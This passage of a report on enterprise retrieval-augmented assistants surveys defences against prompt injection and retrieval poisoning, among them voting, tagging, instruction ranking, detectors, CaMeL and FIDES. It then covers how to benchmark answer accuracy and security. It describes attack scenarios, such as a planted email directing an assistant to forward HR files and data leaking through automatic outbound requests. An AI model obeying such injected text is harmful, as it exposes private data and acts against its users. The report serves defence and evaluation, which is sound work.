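A system can also trust some sources more than others, as RA-RAG does by weighting their credibility. In a simple version, the score of an answer *a* is the sum of the weights of the passages that support it:

score(a) = Σ w(source of p)

If a signed contract has a weight of 1 and an email from outside has a weight of 0.2, the account number in the contract beats a different number in three emails by 1 to 0.6. Six emails would outweigh the contract by 1.2 to 1. The system can prevent this by counting each sender only once, although an attacker can still use several addresses.

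The weights are only as reliable as the provenance records. An outside email's attachment should keep that email's weight even after an employee moves it to the project drive. High weights can also do harm when a trusted source is out of date. For example, the contract may list a bank account that the supplier has since closed. For changes to bank details, the firm should have the system show the conflicting details instead of choosing between them.

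### Answering from each passage separately

A single planted passage can affect how the model interprets everything else in the prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by running the model on one passage at a time and combining the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the run that contains it.

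For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a vote. Suppose ten passages produce six votes for answer A, one for B and three for neither. An attacker who wants B to win replaces some of the passages that support A.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A leads by five votes, so it still wins after two replacements but not after three. Each replacement removes a vote for A and adds one for B, which shrinks the lead by two. In general, if A leads by *L* votes, it is certain to win after *m* replacements when L > 2m.

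An attacker who can only add passages may do less damage, because the new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the three lowest-ranked passages support neither answer, three planted passages make the vote 6 to 4, and A still wins. Xiang and colleagues' condition is that the winner's lead among the remaining genuine passages must be larger than the number of planted passages.

Answers to open questions are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "14 June" and "the pumps arrive on 14 June". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards keywords with low counts and asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords, without any passages. By default, the minimum count for short answers is the smaller of 3 and 0.2 × *n*, where *n* is the number of runs that gave an answer. With ten answers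 the minimum is 2, so RobustRAG discards a keyword that appears only in the answer from one planted passage.

This protection disappears when few passages are relevant. With five answers, the minimum falls to 1, so a word from a single planted passage can survive. The delivery date for the Heron pumps may appear in only one or two passages, so RobustRAG would do little to protect it. A higher minimum would remove the planted date, but perhaps the genuine one too.

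For longer answers, a second version sums the probabilities that the separate runs give each possible next token. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the system uses the token the model predicts without any passages.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG's certified accuracy is the share of test questions it will answer correctly whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Ordinary tests measure a defence only against particular attacks. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69 to 71 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 31 to 38 per cent for open ones.

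These figures apply to ten passages from a Google search, one of them malicious, and to two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Each test had 100 questions. The guarantee weakens as the number of malicious passages grows, and disappears when five of the ten are malicious. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, so a firm that retrieves ten passages would have no guarantee against it if all five were among them.

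The answers that a lower certified score leaves out may still be correct. Certification must cover every possible planted text, and it fails when there are too many keyword combinations to check. In the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried on open questions and biographies, the attacker's answer appeared in 37 to 100 per cent of cases without RobustRAG and in at most 15 per cent with it.

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the question sets. Llama-2-7B answered 78 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly with voting and 79 per cent without it. In one test with Mistral-7B, the version that combines token probabilities lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage could then corrupt a larger share of the votes. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times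 as long as ordinary RAG.

It is also unsuitable for questions whose answers are spread over several passages. One passage might name the pump supplier and another give that supplier's delivery date, but neither run would receive both. The researchers suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. The separate runs should also have no tools, because an instruction in one passage could make its run send an email before the vote.

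### Marking untrusted text

Voting limits the influence of any one passage. Other defences try to make the model treat retrieved text as information, even when it contains instructions. Reddy and Gujral recommend putting text from outside the organisation between special tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. The application has to remove any copies of the tags from the document, or an attacker could write a false closing tag and place instructions after it.

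Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested stronger forms of marking. One inserts a special character throughout the untrusted text, so that every part looks different from the operator's instructions. Another encodes the whole text, which requires a model that can decode it reliably. They report that marking cut the attack success rate in their experiments from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Marking adds little overhead, but it still relies on the model to act on the marks.

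### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give different sources different authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's approach, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools and retrieved documents. In training, OpenAI rewarded the model for ignoring lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. It also included examples with compatible instructions, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore every lower-ranked request.

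Ranking sources works best when the conflict between them is clear. An email that tells the assistant to disregard the operator obviously breaks the ranking. A line such as the earlier request to send a client the revised budget is harder to judge, because the assistant can't tell from the ranking whether the employee wants it to act on the request.

### Injection detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks a passage for hostile instructions before it reaches the main model. It can reject the document or remove the suspicious part. Cui and Liu describe Instruct-Detector, which uses signals from inside a language model and can split a document repeatedly to isolate the injected text.

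Detectors also raise false alarms. Some react to particular words, so they may block a harmless security manual that discusses prompt injection. If the firm indexes 5,000 messages a day and its detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, employees can't find 50 genuine messages from each day in their searches. Relaxing the threshold would restore some of these but let more hostile messages through.

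### When the attacker knows the defence

A low attack success rate may only show that the test used old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger attacks designed around a specific defence can bypass defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules). Because developers have to publish or install a defence before attackers respond to it, attackers can study it and keep trying until something works.

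Few RAG defences have faced such a test. Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and dates, as notable exceptions. Only two of the 56 defence papers they reviewed propose protection against attacks aimed at a broad range of unknown questions, and both focus on keeping text private. A firm therefore has little evidence that published defences would stop a campaign to slant the assistant's recommendations about pumps.

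Marking, training and detectors are still worth using, because they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder. But the firm shouldn't give the assistant access to its payment system just because of a good score against a fixed list of attacks.

### Separating the planner from the reader

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that limits what an injected instruction can do even if a model follows it. One model plans the task and never reads untrusted documents, which go to a second model that can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each action.

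Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and send the amount and due date to the accounts team. A stranger has planted an email that looks like an invoice and tells the assistant to forward HR files to an outside address.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that searches her mail, extracts an amount and a date, and sends both to the accounts team.
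2. The software runs the search, which returns the stranger's email. The planning model doesn't see it.
3. The reading model receives the email and has to return an amount and a date. It may be fooled by the text, but it can't search the HR folder or send anything.
4. The software labels both values with their source, an outside email.
5. Before sending the message, the software checks that the recipient came from the employee's request and that the accounts team may read the contents. It then sends the message.

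The instruction to forward HR files has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the email can't add one. If the employee had asked for a reply to the address given in the invoice, the recipient's address would have come from untrusted text. A suitable policy would then stop the program or require her to confirm the address.

CaMeL doesn't check whether the invoice is accurate, so the stranger can still supply a false amount, and a summary of the email can still be misleading. The firm also has to write the policies. If employees have to confirm too many actions, they may start approving them without looking.

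The design also makes some tasks impossible. The planner can include a second search that uses a supplier's name from the first, but only if that search is in the plan from the start. It can't change the plan in response to something unexpected in a report. Nor can an employee tell the assistant to do whatever her manager requested in his latest email, because CaMeL prevents documents from determining the assistant's actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system.

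### Tracking labels on data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft, propose a related design called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It gives each piece of data one label for how far the system can trust it and another for who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lower level of trust, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

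readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If the assistant summarizes a Heron report that the project team may read and a message that only the project manager may read, only the manager may read the summary. The software therefore refuses to send it to a contractor. This extends the access control lists from the documents to the text the assistant produces from them.

The trust label works in a similar way. Once the planning model has read an email from a stranger, the software treats the model's next decisions as untrusted and can block those with serious consequences. FIDES can also keep the email out of the planning model's context and have a separate model extract a limited answer from it, such as yes or no. This lets the system complete more tasks than it could if it blocked every action after the first outside email.

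Labels can become too restrictive. A summary might use only a harmless sentence from the manager's private message, but it would still inherit the message's label. Unless someone with the right authority releases summaries like this, the assistant becomes less useful with every document it reads. Wrong initial labels also lead to wrong decisions later, which is another reason to keep good provenance records.

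### Blocking automatic outbound requests

A firm can also prevent theft by closing the routes through which data could leave, for example by having the assistant display plain text and never load remote images. Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict browser policy that allows requests only to approved addresses. They report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing some links and embedded images from incoming content.

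The Copilot cases show that the approved addresses must not include services that forward requests elsewhere. The same restrictions have to cover files the assistant creates and programs it runs, and the firm should enforce them in the network as well as in the browser.

These limits remove some useful features, such as live previews of web pages. Private data can still get out if the user clicks a link or sends an answer to someone else. The limits also don't prevent a planted document from adding false facts to an answer.

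### Whether better training is enough

Model developers present injection as a risk they can reduce and manage. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic describes training Claude on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions. The company reports large improvements but says no browser agent is immune. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the model on new weaknesses found by an automated attacker. OpenAI compares injection to scams and doesn't expect anyone to solve it completely.

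The argument for this approach is that other security controls are imperfect too. Firms still use email even though spam filters miss some messages and employees fall for some frauds. Training also improves the assistant while letting it adapt its plan to what it reads. If attacks rarely succeed and the firm can reverse the damage, the drawbacks of a strict design like CaMeL may outweigh its benefits.

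Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends on how often people attack and how much harm each success does. Suppose 500 employees each ask one question a week that brings a hostile email into the prompt, and one attack in 1,000 succeeds. The firm would suffer 26 successful attacks a year. It might tolerate 26 slanted summaries, but probably not 26 thefts from the HR folder. Attackers can also change their methods after a failure, so next month's success rate may be higher than the rate measured in last month's tests.

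The other view is that developers should assume some injections will succeed and limit their effects. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises them to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. If a firm can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be unsuitable. The advice from CISA and its partners to start with lower-risk tasks also fits this view. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without human supervision have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An assistant that reads incoming mail, searches private files and sends messages has all three.

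Architectural limits can also fail, as the isolation of Copilot's code interpreter did. CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct policies and on software that enforces them. But these faults are easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow instructions, because engineers can identify the broken rule, change it and test the change.

Advocates of training and advocates of architectural limits disagree less than they seem to. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that an injected instruction can't make it send data out through a live request. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on training alone. The case for architectural limits is strongest where an assistant can reach private files or take actions that are hard to undo. For a tool that only summarises public documents, training and marking may be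 enough.

Neither approach lets the purchasing department verify whether an account number is genuine. Before paying, an employee still has to call the supplier on a phone number the firm had before the email arrived.

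## Measuring whether the answers are right

An assistant can give a wrong delivery date or account number even when nobody is attacking it, and a firm needs to know how often that happens. The benchmark scores that model developers publish are a poor guide. Many of these benchmarks test the model alone, without the parser, the retriever and the permission filter, any of which can lose the right passage. The tests also tend to cover public facts that the model may have learned in training.

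Private documents can also be harder to search than public ones. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 internal documents from Onyx, the AI software company where most of them work, with 1,000 web pages. The average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 for the company's documents and 0.69 for the web pages. A firm writes repeatedly about the same projects, customers and people, so a question about one Heron report closely matches many documents that don't answer it. Onyx is only one company, but the explanation probably holds for most firms.

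*Overcoming the "Impracticality" of RAG* (2026) reports that most of the RAG benchmarks it surveyed score only the final answer. Such a score measures how often a system fails but does not identify which part to repair. A firm therefore needs to test each part separately as well, but it must still score the final answer, because a good retriever and a good model can work badly together.

### Measures for searches and answers

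The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*:

recall at k = relevant passages among the first k results / all relevant passages

It ignores the order of the first *k* results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes order into account by giving less credit to passages further down the list:

DCG at k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG at k = DCG at k / highest possible DCG at k

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the passage at rank *i*, for example 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a question has two relevant passages. If they come 1st and 2nd, DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, the highest possible value, so nDCG is 1. If they come 4th and 5th, DCG is 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82 and nDCG is 0.50. Recall at 5 is 1 in both cases. Recall is more useful for measuring a first search whose results go to a reranker, and nDCG is more useful for measuring the reranker.

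Answers need measures of their own:

- Correctness is whether the answer agrees with the facts, usually as an expert has recorded them.
- Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support.
- Citation support is the share of cited claims that the cited passage supports.
- Correct refusal is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines to answer. A system that declines everything would score 100 per cent, so the firm also has to count the answerable questions that it declines.

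These measures can give different results for the same answer. In the Heron example, passage P1, the first report, gives 14 June, and P2, the revised report, gives 28 June.

| Passages in the prompt | Answer | Correct | Faithful | Citation supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 28 June, citing P2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P1 | 14 June, citing P1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| P1 and P2 | 28 June, citing P1 | Yes | Yes | No |
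| P1 | 28 June, citing P1 | Yes | No | No |

The answer in the second row is faithful to an outdated document, so comparing answers only with passages will never reveal the error. In the last row, the model gave the right date without using the passages, perhaps by guessing or, if the fact is public, from memory. Such an answer won't change when the contractor files another revision.

Outdated sources cause similar errors in law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the research tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with a legal standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case that was still valid, but the passage it relied on described the overruled decision. Magesh and colleagues therefore call an answer "grounded" only if it rests on law that applies. Computer scientists generally use the word for agreement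 with the retrieved text, even if that text is wrong, so a firm should ask which meaning a vendor's "groundedness" score uses.

### Splitting errors between search and answer

Overall accuracy depends on how often the retriever finds the needed passage and on what the model does in either case:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here *r* is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the passage, *a* is the accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the accuracy on the others. If each question has exactly one relevant passage, *r* is the average recall at *k*. Suppose *r* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2.

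| Change | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Recall rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on found passages rises to 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.80 |

At the start, 24 of every 100 answers are wrong. In 16 of these the passage is missing, and in the other 8 the model has the passage but still answers wrongly. Retrieval offers more room for improvement, since perfect recall would raise accuracy to 0.90 and perfect use of the found passages only to 0.84.

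The table's two improvements differ in size, so it doesn't show that working on retrieval is always better. Raising recall by only five points would give 0.795, about the same as the five-point rise in the last row. The extra passages that a better retriever finds may also be harder to use. If the model correctly answered only 60 per cent of the questions whose passages were newly found, raising recall to 0.9 would give 0.80 instead of 0.83.

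When the passage is missing, the value of *b* does not show whether the other 80 per cent of answers are refusals or confident errors. Both lower accuracy by the same amount, but if the system refuses to give a supplier's bank details, someone has to make a phone call, whereas a wrong answer may mean the payment is lost.

### Two simulated companies

A tester can separate retrieval errors from the model's errors in using the evidence by giving the model the right evidence by hand and comparing the results with those of the full system. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using HERB, a simulated software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Its 39,190 records include chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. A typical question is who wrote and who reviewed a product's requirements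 document. The reviews may be spread across a chat channel and a meeting.

Scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o graded answers about content, and for the other questions the researchers compared names, links and numbers with the correct ones. Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 4.55. Combining keyword and embedding search raised this to 20.61, and letting it search as an agent raised it to 32.96, the highest score for any full system. The table compares three models as finding evidence gets easier.

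| Evidence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches all records | 32.96 | 25.41 | 18.95 |
| Agent searches one product's records | 43.41 | 41.86 | 34.81 |
| All of that product's records in the prompt | 38.84 | 76.55 | 58.66 |
| Only the right evidence in the prompt | 61.73 | 85.76 | 76.92 |

Of the three models, GPT-4o did best on the complete task but worst when given only the right evidence. A firm that chose a model by testing it on hand-picked passages would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash and ended up with a weaker assistant than GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all three, but the reversal is a good reason to test the whole system.

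Gemini scored zero on some questions even when it had the right evidence. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 of these and found that it had reasoned wrongly in 32, overlooked part of the evidence in 16 and given no answer in 2. It often assumed that people who discussed an earlier release had also helped to make it.

EnterpriseRAG-Bench is larger, with about 500,000 artificial documents and 500 questions. A model judges an answer correct if it doesn't conflict with the expected answer. A separate completeness score measures how many of the expected facts the answer contains. Sun and colleagues compared three search methods, all with GPT-5.4 writing the answers.

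| | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search | Agent with command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Completeness | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Recall of documents | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Keyword search had the highest recall even on 125 questions that deliberately shared few words with their documents (43.2 per cent, against 24.8 for embeddings). Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models have trouble with unfamiliar formats, such as support tickets and sales records, as well as with internal names. However, they tested embeddings without merging or reranking, so the result doesn't justify dropping embedding search from a system that also has keyword search. The agent gave the most complete answers but took up to ten minutes on each.

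Recall fell for both keyword and embedding search as the corpus grew from 5,000 documents to the full set, so a pilot with a small part of the firm's files will probably look better than the finished system. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) uses the same corpus at several sizes, and its title suggests that keyword search keeps its advantage as a corpus grows.

### Building a private test set

Both benchmarks describe invented software companies, so they can help a firm choose methods to try but can't predict how accurate its own system will be. The firm needs to test that with its own questions and documents. The best questions are ones employees have already asked, taken from search logs, help-desk tickets or a pilot of the assistant. The testers should keep the original wording, including spelling mistakes and missing context. "When do the pumps come?" is harder to answer than "When does the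 supplier expect to deliver the pumps for project Heron?", and people are more likely to ask it.

For each question, someone who knows the subject writes the expected answer, the facts it must contain and the documents that support it. The answer also needs a date, since it may be right only for a time. Experts will miss some supporting documents, because the same fact may appear in a message they have never seen. To find these, Sun and colleagues ran keyword search, embedding search and an agent on all their questions, then had three model judges check the documents returned. They still treat the answer key as open to correction, but keep it fixed within each release so that the test is the same for every system. The example firm could ask its experts to check only the retrieved documents that are missing from the first answer key.

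Unanswerable questions test whether the assistant declines to answer when the files don't contain the answer. The best ones are closely related to what the files do contain, such as a question about the warranty on the Heron pumps when the files cover only their delivery. On HERB's 699 unanswerable questions, GPT-4o declined 88.70 per cent without retrieval but only 25.32 per cent with keyword and embedding search. The agents' rates ranged from 6.01 to 63.66 per cent.

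All three systems in EnterpriseRAG-Bench declined every unanswerable question. The newer model may explain this, or the questions may have been easier. The benchmark also had only 20 such questions, so a system that wrongly answers 14 per cent of unanswerable questions would still have a 5 per cent chance of declining all 20.

Whether a refusal is correct also depends on who asks. The system should answer a salary question from an HR officer but refuse the same question from an intern. Each test question therefore has to run under a specific user account, and some should run under several. Tests in which users try to get around the permissions are part of security testing.

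Documents should also change during the test. The testers ask for the Heron delivery date, file the revised report, and keep asking until the assistant gives the new date. The delay shows how far the index lags. After the testers delete both reports, the assistant should decline to answer.

Finally, the testers run all the questions with retrieval switched off. If the model still answers 30 per cent of them correctly, those answers came from memory or guessing, and the firm should replace those questions or report them separately. Although GPT-4o had generated HERB's data, it scored zero without retrieval on three of HERB's four kinds of question. It scored 18.19 points on the fourth kind, questions about content, probably because plausible answers earned partial marks.

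Small test sets give imprecise results. If a system answers 76 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 82 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish 76 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent. Narrowing the interval to two points either way takes about 1,750 questions. Comparing two versions on the same questions usually takes fewer, because only the questions they score differently on affect the comparison. The firm should also withhold some questions from the developers, who will otherwise gradually tune the system to the test.

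### Questions written by models

Few firms have 1,750 questions with expert answers. A model can write that many in an afternoon from one document at a time, but its questions differ from employees' questions in ways that affect the result. They tend to repeat the document's words, which favours keyword search. Because each question starts from one passage, answering it rarely requires another. The model also writes each question with the answer in its context, so it can't phrase the question like someone who doesn't know what the document contains.

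Trying to make such questions harder can make them odd. Choubey and colleagues quote one that nobody would ask, from an older benchmark called MultiHop-RAG. It asks which platform is at the centre of discussions in three named publications about voice imitation, "reaction" videos and young people's use of apps at night. For HERB, experts wrote 41 question templates based on what employees look for, and models then generated records containing the evidence. This makes the questions more natural, but the method takes a lot of human work and covers only a small part of what a company does.

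Sun and colleagues used models to write both the documents and the questions, and they describe the flaws that resulted. When a model had only a description of the company to work from, more than 40 of its first 100 documents were very similar to another document. Invented times tended to be round numbers, and invented companies were often called some version of "ACME". Chat threads stayed on topic far more than real ones do. Assigning narrow topics reduced the repetition, but the other flaws partly remain.

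The example firm has real documents, so only its test questions might be unrealistic. It can use a model to draft questions on subjects that the logs don't cover, then have employees reject or rewrite them. It should report results for these questions separately from results for real ones. If embedding search does better on the real questions and keyword search does better on the generated ones, the wording of the generated questions is a likely cause.

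### Fact-by-fact scoring at TREC

Long answers are hard to mark as simply right or wrong. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has scored them fact by fact since 2003. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could take over this scoring in TREC's 2024 RAG evaluation. Participants received 301 questions from Bing search logs and wrote answers of up to 400 words using a collection of 113 million web passages.

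1. An assessor reads the relevant passages and lists up to 20 short facts that a good answer could contain.
2. The assessor marks each fact as vital or merely useful.
3. For each answer, the assessor decides whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The main score is the number of vital facts that the answer fully contains, divided by the number of vital facts.

If a question has ten vital facts and the answer contains six fully and two partly, the score is 0.6, because partial matches earn no credit. A NIST assessor took about 2.5 hours per question to write the list of vital facts, and about one hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted.

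The researchers compared fully automatic scoring with human scoring on 56 questions and 45 sets of answers from different systems. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If *C* pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 + τ) / 2.

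| Compared with automatic scores | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of systems, people edited the lists of facts | 0.887 | 94% |
| Ranking of systems, people wrote the lists of facts | 0.727 | 86% |
| Rankings on single questions, average | 0.36–0.54 | 68–77% |

Averaging over many questions cancels much of the disagreement, so automatic scoring is good enough to choose between two clearly different systems, but the researchers consider it inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a single answer. When people edited the facts and the model only matched them to the answers, average τ on single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

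The model was also stricter than the human assessors. With the same edited facts, it found full support in 27.2 per cent of cases and they found it in 35.6 per cent. A firm that switched from human to automatic scoring would see its score fall even if the answers stayed the same.

This method measures only how much of the required content an answer includes. An answer with every vital fact and five false claims would get full marks, and citations don't affect the score. The firm has to add a check for contradictions, as EnterpriseRAG-Bench does by giving an answer no points for completeness if it is incorrect.

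### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial RAG products in 2024, when some vendors advertised legal citations free of hallucinations. They publicly registered 202 questions before the test so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. They scored every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations.

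| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | More than one in six |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's figure in the last column is about the same as Lexis+ AI's, mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. More than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinated.

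Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which probably raised its error rate. If each claim has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, and an answer with twenty has a 67 per cent chance. The researchers also found answers that clearly misread court decisions, including some that stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

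To check the scoring, a fourth person marked 48 answers again without seeing the first marks. The two sets of marks agreed on 85.4 per cent of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.77, which is high for questions this complicated.

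The results are now old, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) argues that nobody should still use them against today's vendors. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the results cover neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Yet researchers still cite them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) repeats the figure of one in six, which was the lowest rate in the range. Researchers may still rely on the old results partly because nothing has replaced them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviewed the research on legal AI and found that each study had measured a different task.

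The closest thing to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers working without generative AI answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, source quality for 40 per cent and presentation for 10 per cent. The AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent.

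ChatGPT matched the specialised products' average accuracy of 80 per cent, but the specialised products scored six points higher for their sources. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so this wasn't a comparison of models with and without retrieval. All the AI products except ChatGPT did worse on questions that involved several jurisdictions.

These results suggest that legal tools had become useful by 2025, but they don't show how much the 2024 products have improved, because Vals AI tested none of them. It also awarded partial marks, so 80 per cent accuracy doesn't mean that 20 per cent of the answers were hallucinated. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. A firm considering such a tool will learn more by testing it on 200 of its own questions than from these results.

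### Model judges and human graders

Grading 200 answers by hand after every change to the system takes a lot of work, so many developers have a model do it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model judges with human graders, and how closely they agree depends heavily on what the judge has to decide.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 judge on a policy assistant for students. Both the judge and the human graders marked each answer from 0 to 2.

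| | Human average | Judge average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the passages | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

The judge and the people gave almost identical average scores for agreement with the passages, but they often marked individual answers differently. The judge gave higher scores for correctness than people did, and its agreement with them was only slightly better than chance. Checking agreement with the passages is easier because the judge can compare the answer with the text. The test covered a single assistant built on a small model, so the exact numbers may not apply to other systems.

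Specialist subjects seem to cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which models sat a Polish legal exam and GPT-4o marked their work using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were close to the exam committee's, but it gave very high marks for legal reasoning in which the committee found many weaknesses. GPT-4o is an old model, but the GPT-5.4 result suggests that leniency about correctness hasn't disappeared.

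Agreement between model judges doesn't show that people would agree with them, because the judges can make the same mistakes. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other on 89.4 per cent of decisions about correctness and 92.3 per cent of those about refusals. High percentages are also easy to reach when most answers are good. If two judges each accepted 90 per cent of answers, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, and agreement of 89.4 per cent would give a kappa of only 0.41.

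Correlation can also mislead, because a judge that gives every answer one mark too many correlates perfectly with the human graders but never agrees with them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and Zhou (2025) therefore tested 54 models as judges in two steps. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, then used kappa to check whether each judge agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Some judges were more consistent than human graders usually are, which makes them convenient, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

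The firm can correct for a judge's errors if people grade a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the sample shows that the judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepts 79.4 per cent of all answers, the true accuracy is

(0.794 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.76

Without this correction, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.80 would look like one from 0.794 to 0.82. The correction works only for averages and can't show which answers the judge graded wrongly. The firm has to repeat the human grading after a major change, because a new model may make errors that the judge is worse at spotting.

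Ordinary software can grade many of the answers that matter most to the firm, without a language model as judge. It can compare a delivery date or an account number with the answer key, provided the assistant gives the value in a fixed format. People can then spend their grading time on contract terms, summaries and other answers that software can't check this way.

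## Measuring security and leakage

An assistant can answer every ordinary question correctly and still show an intern a salary review or obey an instruction in a stranger's email. Tests of answer quality rarely reveal either fault, because they use genuine documents and honest questions. The firm also needs tests with hostile documents and with users who ask for information they aren't allowed to see. The model developer's safety tests can't replace these, because retrieved passages can change how the model responds to the same question.

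### Safe models with safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) measured this change with 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. Each model answered the questions once without retrieval and once with five paragraphs found by keyword search in English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and those answers covered all 16 risk categories instead of seven.

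Wikipedia might have supplied the harmful information, so the researchers had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. For 94.7 per cent of the questions, none of the five paragraphs was flagged by both models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the tested models.

| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
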